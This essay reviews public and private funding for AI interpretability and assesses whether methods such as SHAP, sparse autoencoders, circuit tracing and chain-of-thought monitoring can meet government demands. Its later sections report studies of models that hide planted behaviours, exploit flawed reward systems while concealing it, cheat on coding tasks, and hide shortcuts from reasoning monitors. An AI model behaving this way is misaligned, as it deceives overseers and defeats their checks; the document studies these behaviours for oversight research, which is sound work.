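Later researchers in mechanistic interpretability have kept the interventions Bau's group used more than its focus on single units. Single neurons in a language model rarely represent one concept, so many researchers now use sparse autoencoders to find features, which they label and suppress much as Bau's group did with units. AI Forge demands testable causal claims, which call for the same kind of experiment.

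Other sources describe Bau's work in further ways. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, lists Bau among the people trying to understand networks from the inside. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) presents NDIF as a remedy for a market split between closed models, which outsiders cannot examine, and open ones, which have other drawbacks. NDIF itself aims to advance understanding of what models can do, where they fail, how safe they are and how they affect society.

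The case disproves the claim that a label always confines researchers to its own questions. It is much weaker evidence of how often they study other questions. Bau is an unusually successful scientist, and a researcher whose XAI proposal was rejected because it had no role for users would have had no XAI grant to acknowledge. Acknowledgements also do not show who paid for which experiment. DARPA's money may have made the 2020 study possible, or NSF might have funded all of it anyway.

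The proposals would be better evidence of whether the label changes the research. Once AI Forge makes its awards, someone could compare a winning group's DARPA proposal with its earlier proposals to NSF. The label would have made little difference if only the introduction had changed, but a good deal of difference if the group had replaced an open question about how models represent facts with a twelve-month project on supply convoys.

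## How much public money goes to interpretability

No government publishes a total for interpretability research. The United States now funds it alongside AI control and robustness, and Britain funds it as one part of alignment research, so officials can announce a large sum without deciding how much will go towards understanding models. The clearest and oldest figures come from DARPA's XAI programme, which had its own line in the US defence budget.

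### What XAI cost

DARPA's budget books give three figures for each programme: last year's amount, this year's amount and the request for next year. The figure for a given year can change considerably from one book to the next. In February 2018, DARPA (2018) requested $22.0 million for XAI in fiscal year 2019. A year later, DARPA (2019) put the 2019 amount at $18.8 million, 14% less. Where two books cover the same year, the table uses the later figure.

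| Fiscal year | XAI | Wider AI project that included XAI | XAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $11.1 million | $55.9 million | 20% |
| 2018 | $17.4 million | $69.2 million | 25% |
| 2019 | $18.8 million | $96.9 million | 19% |
| 2020 (request) | $26.1 million | $161.2 million | 16% |

The four years add up to $73.4 million, or $47.4 million without the 2020 request. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues write in their retrospective, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*, that the research ran into 2021, but neither sum includes fiscal year 2021. XAI's budget grew every year, but after 2018 DARPA planned to expand its other AI work much faster.

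The total depends on which programmes count as interpretability research. It should exclude DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, although DARPA described it as "an outgrowth" of XAI. Assured Autonomy looked for ways to guarantee that a system which learns will stay safe. A proof that a drone will never leave its permitted area, for example, does not explain why the drone turned left. The programme cost almost as much as XAI, at $17.5 million in 2019, so including it would nearly double the figures from 2018 onwards.

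### AI Forge's missing total

DARPA expects to make "several" AI Forge awards a year, for projects that cost $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year. In its notice to universities, it did not give a total or a separate sum for interpretability.

The first round's cap of $1.5 million per project is comparable to XAI's funding per team. XAI had 11 development teams and a psychology team. If they had split the 2019 budget equally, each would have received about $1.6 million, minus the cost of the evaluation. But XAI funded about a dozen teams over four years. To match XAI's 2019 budget, AI Forge would have to fund 13 interpretability projects a year at the first-round cap.

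That seems unlikely if "several" has its usual meaning. If DARPA made six awards a year at the cap and divided them equally among interpretability, control and robustness, interpretability would get $3 million a year. The Governing Council could choose quite differently, and later rounds may have a higher cap.

### The Alignment Project's £27 million

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 as a £15 million fund. By February 2026 new partners had added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. The UK government described this money as "now available", but AISI now says the same sum was awarded in the first round. If the first 60 or so projects used up all the money, that would help explain why the planned second round never opened, though AISI's notice gives no reason.

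Some of the £27 million is private money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Microsoft's contribution is undisclosed, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's AI alignment coalition*. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic funders are also backers. The public share is at most £21.4 million and probably lower.

Canada's contribution comes through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, which announced C$1 million for four projects. Each project gets C$165,000 for one year and may get a second year of funding (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The firm commitment is therefore C$660,000 in grants, which would rise to C$1.32 million if CIFAR renewed all four. The announced C$1 million matches neither sum, perhaps because CIFAR expects to renew only some of the grants or has included other support. CIFAR also counts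 the projects as part of Canada's own AI safety programme, so adding the Canadian and British totals would probably count this money twice.

The number of projects on a subject is a poor guide to the money spent on it, because a theorist who needs one assistant costs far less than a team that trains models. Dividing £27 million by 60 projects gives an average of £450,000, but AISI awarded grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. If 20 projects had received £1 million each and the other 40 had received £175,000 each, the average would still be £450,000, though no project would have received close to that amount. The Canadian grants are only about £90,000 a year each.

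### How much of it is interpretability?

In this section, a project counts as plainly interpretability research if its main aim is to find out why a trained model behaves as it does, whether by studying its internals or its behaviour.

The announcements by AISI and CIFAR describe seven projects. None of AISI's three examples passes: LawZero is designing a new kind of system, the Stanford team is testing a training method, and the third project applies economics. The four Canadian projects, as Brooks describes them, are:

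- Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto is using game theory to seek guarantees about groups of AI agents.
- Linglong Kong at the University of Alberta is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that has started to misbehave.
- Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, is estimating the rates of failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests.
- Yonatan Kahn at Toronto is generating artificial data from particle physics, so that researchers know the true quantities behind the data and can check whether a model has learned them.

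None of the seven projects counts as interpretability under a strict definition. Kahn's comes closest because it studies what a model has learned, but it is mainly about how learning works in general. A looser definition could include three of the seven: Kahn's project, LawZero's work on inspectable reasoning, and Stanford's attempt to predict the results of training.

Seven projects are too few to show what share of the funding goes to interpretability. If 19 of the 60 projects were plainly interpretability, a random sample of seven would still include none of them about 6% of the time. A share of almost a third, worth about £9 million if the projects were of average size, is therefore hard to rule out. The seven also weren't chosen at random. AISI picked its three to show the fund's range, and the other four all come from one country. Applying the rule to AISI's full list of awardees would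 give a better estimate, and knowing the amount of each grant would improve it further.

As a rough cross-check, ResearchConnect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a notice for applicants, lists interpretability as one of about eleven research areas. An equal split would give it £2.5 million, which is a reasonable guess with a wide margin of error in both directions. Its share could easily be smaller, since UK AISI deliberately concentrated on areas it thinks AI safety researchers underrate, and interpretability was already popular with them. It could also be larger if interpretability attracted more good applications than areas such as cryptography.

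AISI's smaller grants add little identifiable funding for interpretability. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as cyber-attacks and misuse, and a programme that chose 20 projects on risks to society. Neither has interpretability as a heading. These totals also exclude the salaries and computing costs of the institute's own Model Transparency team.

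### The sums side by side

NSF's $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the shared facility for studying large models, is much easier to classify because nearly everything NDIF does helps researchers examine models' internals.

| Programme | Amount | Period | Source of money | Official label | Share that is plainly interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | $73.4 million, including a request of $26.1 million | Fiscal years 2017–2020 | US defence budget | Explainable AI | Nearly all, if studies of users count |
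| NDIF | $9 million | Four years from 2024 | NSF | Research infrastructure | Nearly all |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | First round, 2025–26 | Governments, companies and philanthropists | Alignment and control | Perhaps a tenth |
| AI Forge | $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, with no total | Up to a year per project | US government | Interpretability, control and robustness | A third, if the three strands get equal shares |

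The European Union is missing because it funds explainable AI through grants within its general research programmes, and getting a total would require going through those grants one by one.

On these assumptions, the three current programmes together provide less than half as much a year as DARPA alone budgeted for XAI in 2019, before allowing for inflation. NDIF's award averages $2.25 million a year, and AI Forge might add $3 million. The guess for the Alignment Project is about $3.3 million, even if the researchers spent it all in one year.

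The comparison shows that the programmes officials mention most often are small, but it doesn't show that governments have cut interpretability research by half. It leaves out AISI's own staff, the programmes in China and at UKRI, and all ordinary NSF grants to researchers who study neural networks.

### Does the money follow the words?

The White House devoted a section of the US AI Action Plan to interpretability, control and robustness, but it is unclear whether this brought more money for interpretability. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper by congressional staff for a House Science Committee hearing, summarised progress six months after the plan came out. It described the recommendation on interpretability but gave no sum. It did give sums for other work. NSF had offered up to $100 million for automated laboratories that scientists can operate remotely, in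 line with one recommendation, and had promised $75 million towards open AI models for science, alongside $77 million from the chip company Nvidia.

The White House named interpretability as a research priority for fiscal year 2027, then asked Congress to cut NSF's budget for that year by 54.7%, to $3.96 billion. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) reports that $655.2 million of this would go to AI, less than NSF had planned for 2025. NSF expected to fund only 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%, so interpretability researchers would have had much worse odds of getting a grant despite the field's priority status.

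The White House requested $853.9 million for NIST, a cut of 53.8%, but about two-thirds of the cut came from removing one-off projects that Congress had added the year before. Funding for NIST's AI work would grow from $56 million to $73 million. Most of the increase was for CAISI, the centre for AI standards that helps to guide AI Forge. CAISI's budget would more than double to $27 million. According to the House Science Committee, about $11 million of the new money was for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, and $5 million was for publishing evaluations and promoting models that protect "free speech and American values". Some of those evaluations might use interpretability methods, but the request did not set aside money to develop such methods.

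These were requests, and Congress sets the budget, but they are good evidence that the White House wanted to fund evaluation much more than interpretability.

The emphasis governments place on interpretability has so far been a poor guide to how much they spend on it. The two clearest American sums, for XAI and NDIF, both predate the Action Plan. Britain gave interpretability less prominence than the White House did, treating it as one research area among many, but AISI had already awarded its grants while AI Forge was still choosing its first projects.

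The timing makes this result less damning for the United States. According to Gunning and colleagues, DARPA formulated XAI in 2015 and the research began in 2017. At the same pace, research prompted by the July 2025 plan would begin in mid-2027. XAI's budget also started at $11.1 million and grew. AI Forge's could do the same, and a line for it in a future DARPA budget book would be much better evidence of funding than any strategy.

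### Private money

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has quickly overtaken the British fund. When the Alignment Project launched with £15 million (about $20 million), Transformer compared that sum with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest philanthropic funder, had given to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. In 2026 the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, approved $160 million for a single organisation, Resolution. Coefficient Giving describes this in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* as its largest AI safety grant ever. Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began, leads Resolution.

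Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists $108 million of the grant as guaranteed. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. The guaranteed part alone is about three times the size of the Alignment Project, which is worth about $36 million.

But Resolution's subject is alignment, so, as with the public grants, outsiders cannot tell how much of its grant will pay for interpretability. Open Philanthropy's earlier grants were a little clearer. It gave $15.7 million to alignment projects and listed interpretability as a separate research direction. The recipients included David Bau and Surya Ganguli, who have also received public money, Bau from NSF and DARPA and Ganguli through the Alignment Project. Public and private funders can therefore both count the same researcher's work as their own.

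AI companies do not publish their interpretability budgets, but they could outspend governments. A hypothetical company that employed 30 researchers at $1 million each, including computing costs, would spend $30 million a year, more than DARPA requested for XAI in 2020. Slightly better evidence comes from Resolution, which expects its $160 million to put rigorous alignment research on "(closer to) even footing" with the leading companies, presumably because it thinks the companies spend more.

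### Too little, or rightly left to industry?

The British government called alignment "one of the most urgent technical challenges of our time", but the fund it created has paid out at most £27 million, including money from other funders. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, asked whether spending on safety could keep up with the industry's growth. There seem to have been more good projects than grants. AISI turned down 41 of the 101 proposals it shortlisted and helped to improve. Funding those 41 at the average grant would have cost another £18.5 million. Some were no doubt weak, but if the government believed the problem was that urgent, it might have funded more of them.

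The same argument applies to NSF, on a larger scale. According to the House Science Committee, the agency's former director told Congress in 2021 that it was funding only half of the proposals that deserved it. The White House has since proposed cutting its budget by more than half.

Governments may be right to spend little on interpretability. AI companies have the models, the computing power and a strong commercial reason to know why their products fail, and a public grant is wasted if it pays for something a company would have done anyway. AISI's preference for underrated subjects follows this logic, as does the White House's instruction to agencies to avoid areas of AI research with plenty of private capital.

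This argument is decent for general methods such as sparse autoencoders, which companies already study, but bad for work they have no reason to pay for, such as tools that help a rejected loan applicant show that her postcode was the reason. It also fails for independent checking. A company can publish an excellent study of its own model, but outsiders without the computing power to run a comparable one have to take much of it on trust.

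NDIF gives researchers some computing power for studying models whose weights are public. Its $2.25 million a year is about 0.3% of what NSF requested for AI in 2027. Doubling that funding would cost as much as one and a half AI Forge projects at the first-round cap.

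## Whether current methods can do what governments ask

How much governments should spend on interpretability depends partly on how well it works. A legislature can require a method that reliably finds the right explanation, and an army can use it on a mission. If a method is often wrong and nobody can tell when, governments can still fund research to improve it, but they should not rely on it for decisions about loans or convoys.

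Current methods are closer to meeting some government demands than others. Explaining a loan decision to the applicant is much easier than finding what inside a language model caused its behaviour. Many models also write out their reasoning, which takes little effort to read but may not be true.

### Dividing a decision among its inputs

A bank with a complicated neural network can use a feature-attribution method, which gives each input a share of the responsibility for a prediction. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021) defines additive methods as those whose shares add up to roughly the model's output. SHAP, a popular additive method, calculates the shares using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

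Suppose the average applicant scores 650 and the rejected applicant scores 570. SHAP divides the difference of 80 points between her debts and her postcode by starting from the average and adding her details one at a time. The order matters if the effects overlap, as they often do in a real network. If her debts come first, they lower the expected score by 30 points and her postcode lowers it by another 50. If her postcode comes first, it takes off 60 and her debts take off 20. SHAP averages the two orders:

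Debts: (−30 − 20) / 2 = −25

Postcode: (−50 − 60) / 2 = −55

The bank could then tell her that her postcode took off 55 points and her debts took off 25. Ten inputs would have more than three million possible orders, so in practice software estimates the averages.

The result also depends on whom the bank compares her with. Suppose it uses only people from her own postcode, who score 590 on average. They all have the same postcode penalty, so SHAP gives her postcode a share of zero and attributes the remaining 20 points to her debts. Both calculations are correct, but the second wouldn't show her that her postcode mattered.

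### Different methods, different reasons

The bank can choose the method as well as the comparison group. LIME, another popular method, makes small changes to an application and fits a simple formula to the network's responses. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight well-known methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all approximate the network near the case being explained. They differ in which nearby cases they use and how they measure the fit. Practitioners have no principled way to choose among them and often go by personal preference.

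The choice of method can change most of the explanation. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) compared three methods, SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, on the same transactions, with six inputs in each explanation. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53.0% of their inputs, SHAP and LIME shared 41.0%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5%.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared how methods rank the inputs. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. But two methods based on gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output, had a correlation of 0.001, so their rankings were essentially unrelated. LIME and SHAP agreed less on text and on tables, the kind of data in a loan application. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reported median correlations below 0.5 across six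 methods and four benchmarks.

Differences between LIME and SHAP could affect a discrimination case. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) applied both methods to data on people's incomes. LIME ranked sex and marital status higher than SHAP did, while SHAP tended to rank race and occupation higher. A lender accused of discrimination would therefore have a reason to prefer whichever method ranked the trait at issue lower.

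Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that disagreement comes mainly from how methods measure an effect, not from differences in quality. The two SHAP calculations for the applicant, for example, answer different questions. But she asked why the bank refused her, and the answer depends on a technical choice she will never see. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a proof that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, including a form of faithfulness, so better engineering cannot fully remove the problem.

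To test faithfulness directly, researchers need a model whose real rule they know. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labelled fields. Each model followed a rule that used one to four of the fields. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. When the models gave no reasons or false ones, gradient-based attribution raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. This suggests that attribution contains some information about a model's rule, but not much. The result is only indirect evidence about SHAP, which works differently.

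The evidence supports using attribution to decide what to investigate. An auditor with dozens of inputs to check could start with those that several methods rank highly. But the evidence doesn't support accepting an attribution chart as the explanation that EU law requires, because the Court of Justice requires an account of the principles "actually applied" to a person's data. A bank can establish those principles more directly by changing one input and rerunning the application, and an authority can repeat the test. Governments can reasonably require this test by law today, provided that the bank must also test inputs it would prefer not to disclose.

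### How a sparse autoencoder works

Finding the cause of a language model's behaviour is harder. The input may be thousands of words long, and a safety researcher who knows which words mattered still does not know whether the model was trying to deceive anyone. The researcher has to look for the cause in the model's hidden states, where each neuron typically responds to many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. Its encoder turns a hidden state, x, into a long list of strengths, one for each feature in a large dictionary, and most of the strengths are zero. Each feature has a direction of its own, and the decoder multiplies the directions by the strengths and adds them up to get x̂, an approximation of the original state:

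x̂ = Σ z_j d_j

Here z_j is the strength of feature j and d_j is its direction. Engineers train the encoder and the dictionary together on hidden states from a great deal of text. The standard training goal, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it, is to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_j

The first term is the error in the approximation. The second penalises using many features or strong ones, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

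The toy network that packs three concepts into two neurons shows why the penalty is necessary. Its concepts have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The hidden state (−1, 1.74) could contain only the second concept, at strength 2, or all three, at strengths 1, 3 and 1, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Both descriptions have zero error, so the error term does not distinguish them. The penalty favours the simpler one, whose strengths add up to 2 instead of 5. Researchers rely on the simpler description being the true one, but it may not be.

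After training, researchers give each feature a label, such as "legal terminology", based on the passages that activate it most strongly.

### Do the features mean anything?

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right features by constructing artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of the test, where some features were much rarer than others, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the 3,200, and the best recovered 43%. All four still explained 71% of the variation in the hidden states, a score that could be mistaken for success. They found mainly the most common features, which would be a serious weakness in safety testing if signs of deception are rare.

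The researchers also deliberately weakened some autoencoders, for example by keeping the features' directions close to their random starting values. On hidden states from real models, the weakened autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, and normal ones scored 0.90. In a test of using the features to edit a model's behavior, the weakened ones scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. The usual scores are therefore poor evidence that normal autoencoders have learned something useful, though the autoencoders may have done so.

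Simple probes are a more practical comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained directly on hidden states with probes trained on an autoencoder's features. It used 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method that did best on a validation set and scored it on fresh examples. Adding the autoencoder to the choices slightly lowered the average score. It also did not help when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, where the researchers had expected it to.

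Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result when they tried to detect harmful requests, including some disguised in ways that were not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect. Probes that used about 20 sparse autoencoder features worked on familiar kinds of request but did distinctly worse on new ones. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

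An autoencoder might reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for, because it doesn't need labelled examples as a linear probe does. Smith and colleagues used one to discover that the harmful and harmless requests in their data had different formatting, such as brackets at the end. A probe could have appeared to detect harm when it had only learned to detect the brackets. The team thinks it could have found the error in other ways given more time, but this kind of debugging is still one of the better uses for autoencoders.

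### Tracing a circuit

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to work out how a model's active features connect to produce an answer, which a list of those features does not show. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

The researchers first replaced part of the model with a trained substitute that does roughly the same calculations, using 30 million features instead of ordinary neurons. For a given prompt, they added correction terms wherever the substitute differed from the original. They then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer. They cut the resulting graph down to its most influential parts and grouped related features by hand.

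When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for "Dallas" appeared to activate features for "Texas", which combined with those for "capital" to give the answer. A direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" also contributed. But the graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to test it on the original. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, the original model answered "Sacramento".

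The same method also worked on a model that other researchers had trained to get high scores from a flawed scoring system and to conceal that it was doing so. Lindsey and colleagues found that one feature representing the system's flaws was active in all 100 chat prompts they tried, but in only one of the 100 when they removed the chat formatting. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the chat prompts and in at most 3% of the unformatted ones. The model had a habit of adding an unrequested verse about the poem it had just written, and suppressing these features cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. This is close to what a safety institute wants, but the researchers already knew what the model was hiding.

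Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the graphs for those prompts captured a small fraction of what the model did. Interpreting a graph takes longer than calculating one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that open software can calculate a graph in a few seconds to two minutes, depending on the model's size.

### Comparisons with black-box tools

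A method can fail on most prompts and still be worth using if it finds things that other methods miss. Several recent studies have tested this by giving AI agents different tools and comparing the agents' results.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models with planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that the models did not admit to when asked. An agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. With the best black-box tool, which used a second model to write varied prompts, it succeeded 58.0% of the time. On one group of models, white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but sparse autoencoders helped little on any group. One tool, meant to steer models towards honesty, reduced success to 22.3%.

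These results may partly reflect how well the agent used the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence that the agent ignored or misread, so an expert might do better with the same output. But a government that wants to check hundreds of systems would have to rely on agents or non-expert staff.

In the *Pando* experiments, neither sparse autoencoders nor circuit tracing reliably helped the agent predict decisions. Zhong and colleagues argue that this was a favourable test because the rules were simple and used few fields. A variance analysis suggested that the tools failed because they mostly revealed which fields the model was reading and their values, and much less about which fields determined the decision.

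Planted rules and behaviours may differ from the ones that models acquire in ordinary training. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. Misleading parameter names had evidently caused most of the errors, because the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts after an agent changed the names from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

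The researchers collected many such experiments and asked other agents to predict the results. Giving the agents three tools that read hidden states, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve their predictions. The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One tool's output included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the changes that had a real effect.

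This supports DARPA's complaint in AI Forge that many interpretability methods find only correlations. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agents change anything inside the models, so this is not evidence against the causal methods DARPA wants instead. The renamed parameters also show that researchers can sometimes find a cause without looking inside a model. A complete investigation of this kind cost only one or two dollars.

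Linear probes are the white-box method closest to practical use. A military could use one to warn of a known danger if it had labelled examples and had tested the probe in conditions like those of the mission. It would also have to expect false alarms, which made AISI's researchers lose confidence in their probes during the auditing game. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing are useful for suggesting hypotheses in research and in testing before release. A certifying official could not yet require either for approval, because a convoy planner might fail the requirement three times out of four only because the method didn't work.

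### Is the model's written reasoning true?

Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers requires no access to its hidden states, and it often works. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers found that a monitoring model could catch another model cheating on coding tasks far more effectively when it read that model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested models with planted biases and found that black-box audits succeeded more often on models that stated the bias in their reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

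*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes ways to check whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Researchers can ask for an answer without any reasoning, insert a mistake into the reasoning, or replace it with meaningless filler. Suppose someone edits the convoy planner's reasoning to say, falsely, that the northern bridge has collapsed. If the planner still sends the convoy over the bridge, its decision probably did not depend on the written reasoning.

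Another common test plants a hint in the question, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they used in only 1–20% of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports much better results for 12 models with public weights, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's score better than size did. In another study, rewarding a model only for correct answers made its reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful without reducing its accuracy.

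The exact figures are tentative because they depend on how faithfulness is measured, including which classifier judges the reasoning (*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, 2026). Planted hints are also artificial. But *Lie to Me* cites work that found frequent unfaithfulness in more natural settings, and Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku started from a target answer and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it.

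Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any product, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. References to shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of undisclosed ones roughly quadrupled.

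In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The pressure therefore probably caused the change, though one small run cannot show how large the effect would be in a commercial model. An inspector who read only the reasoning from the run with pressure would have concluded that the model was improving.

Other kinds of training may help. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would change their own behaviour, and checked the predictions by experiment. The models improved even on kinds of prompt they had not been trained on. This training rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour correctly, whereas the pressure in Google's run made the model less likely to mention a shortcut. Most governments want models to explain their behaviour in their own words, but training models to do this gave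 mixed results.

Governments can use a model's written reasoning as a warning sign. If a model writes that it plans to sabotage a task, a monitor should stop it, but the absence of suspicious reasoning is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. The EU's code of practice already gives some outside evaluators access to models' reasoning, and they would also need to know whether the developer had penalised any of it during training. Written reasoning is not reliable enough to serve as the explanation that a bank or an employer owes to someone it has rejected.

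### Requiring explanations before the methods are ready

One could argue that governments should require explanations anyway, because companies will not develop good methods until they need them. A bank gains little from choosing a model that is easy to explain. Developers can make models easier to explain when they have a reason to. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), for example, proposes training a model so that different attribution methods agree more about its decisions. Few companies would bother with such training unless a customer or a regulator asked for it. Delay also does harm, since banks and employers are already rejecting people who cannot find out why.

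Companies may supply plausible but false explanations. A bank under pressure to explain a decision could try several attribution methods and comparison groups, then send whichever result looked best. The proposal to require agreement between methods could backfire, because two methods can agree on the wrong reason. Most recipients would not notice a false explanation. People in DARPA's XAI studies preferred systems that explained their decisions, and an applicant cannot check a letter against the network. Google's training run showed a similar problem, since pressure on what the model wrote changed the writing without reducing the shortcuts.

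Both arguments are right about some uses. A requirement creates demand for true explanations only if somebody outside the company can catch false ones. An official can already check the explanation for a credit score by rerunning the application, so the case for waiting is weak in lending.

Nobody can yet reliably check an account of what happened inside a large language model, so a law requiring such accounts would mostly produce confident but unverified explanations. A government could instead require developers to keep records, let inspectors rerun a system with changed inputs, and report how often their explanations correctly predicted the results. A company whose explanations were right in a quarter of cases would have to publish that figure, which would give its competitors a reason to do better.
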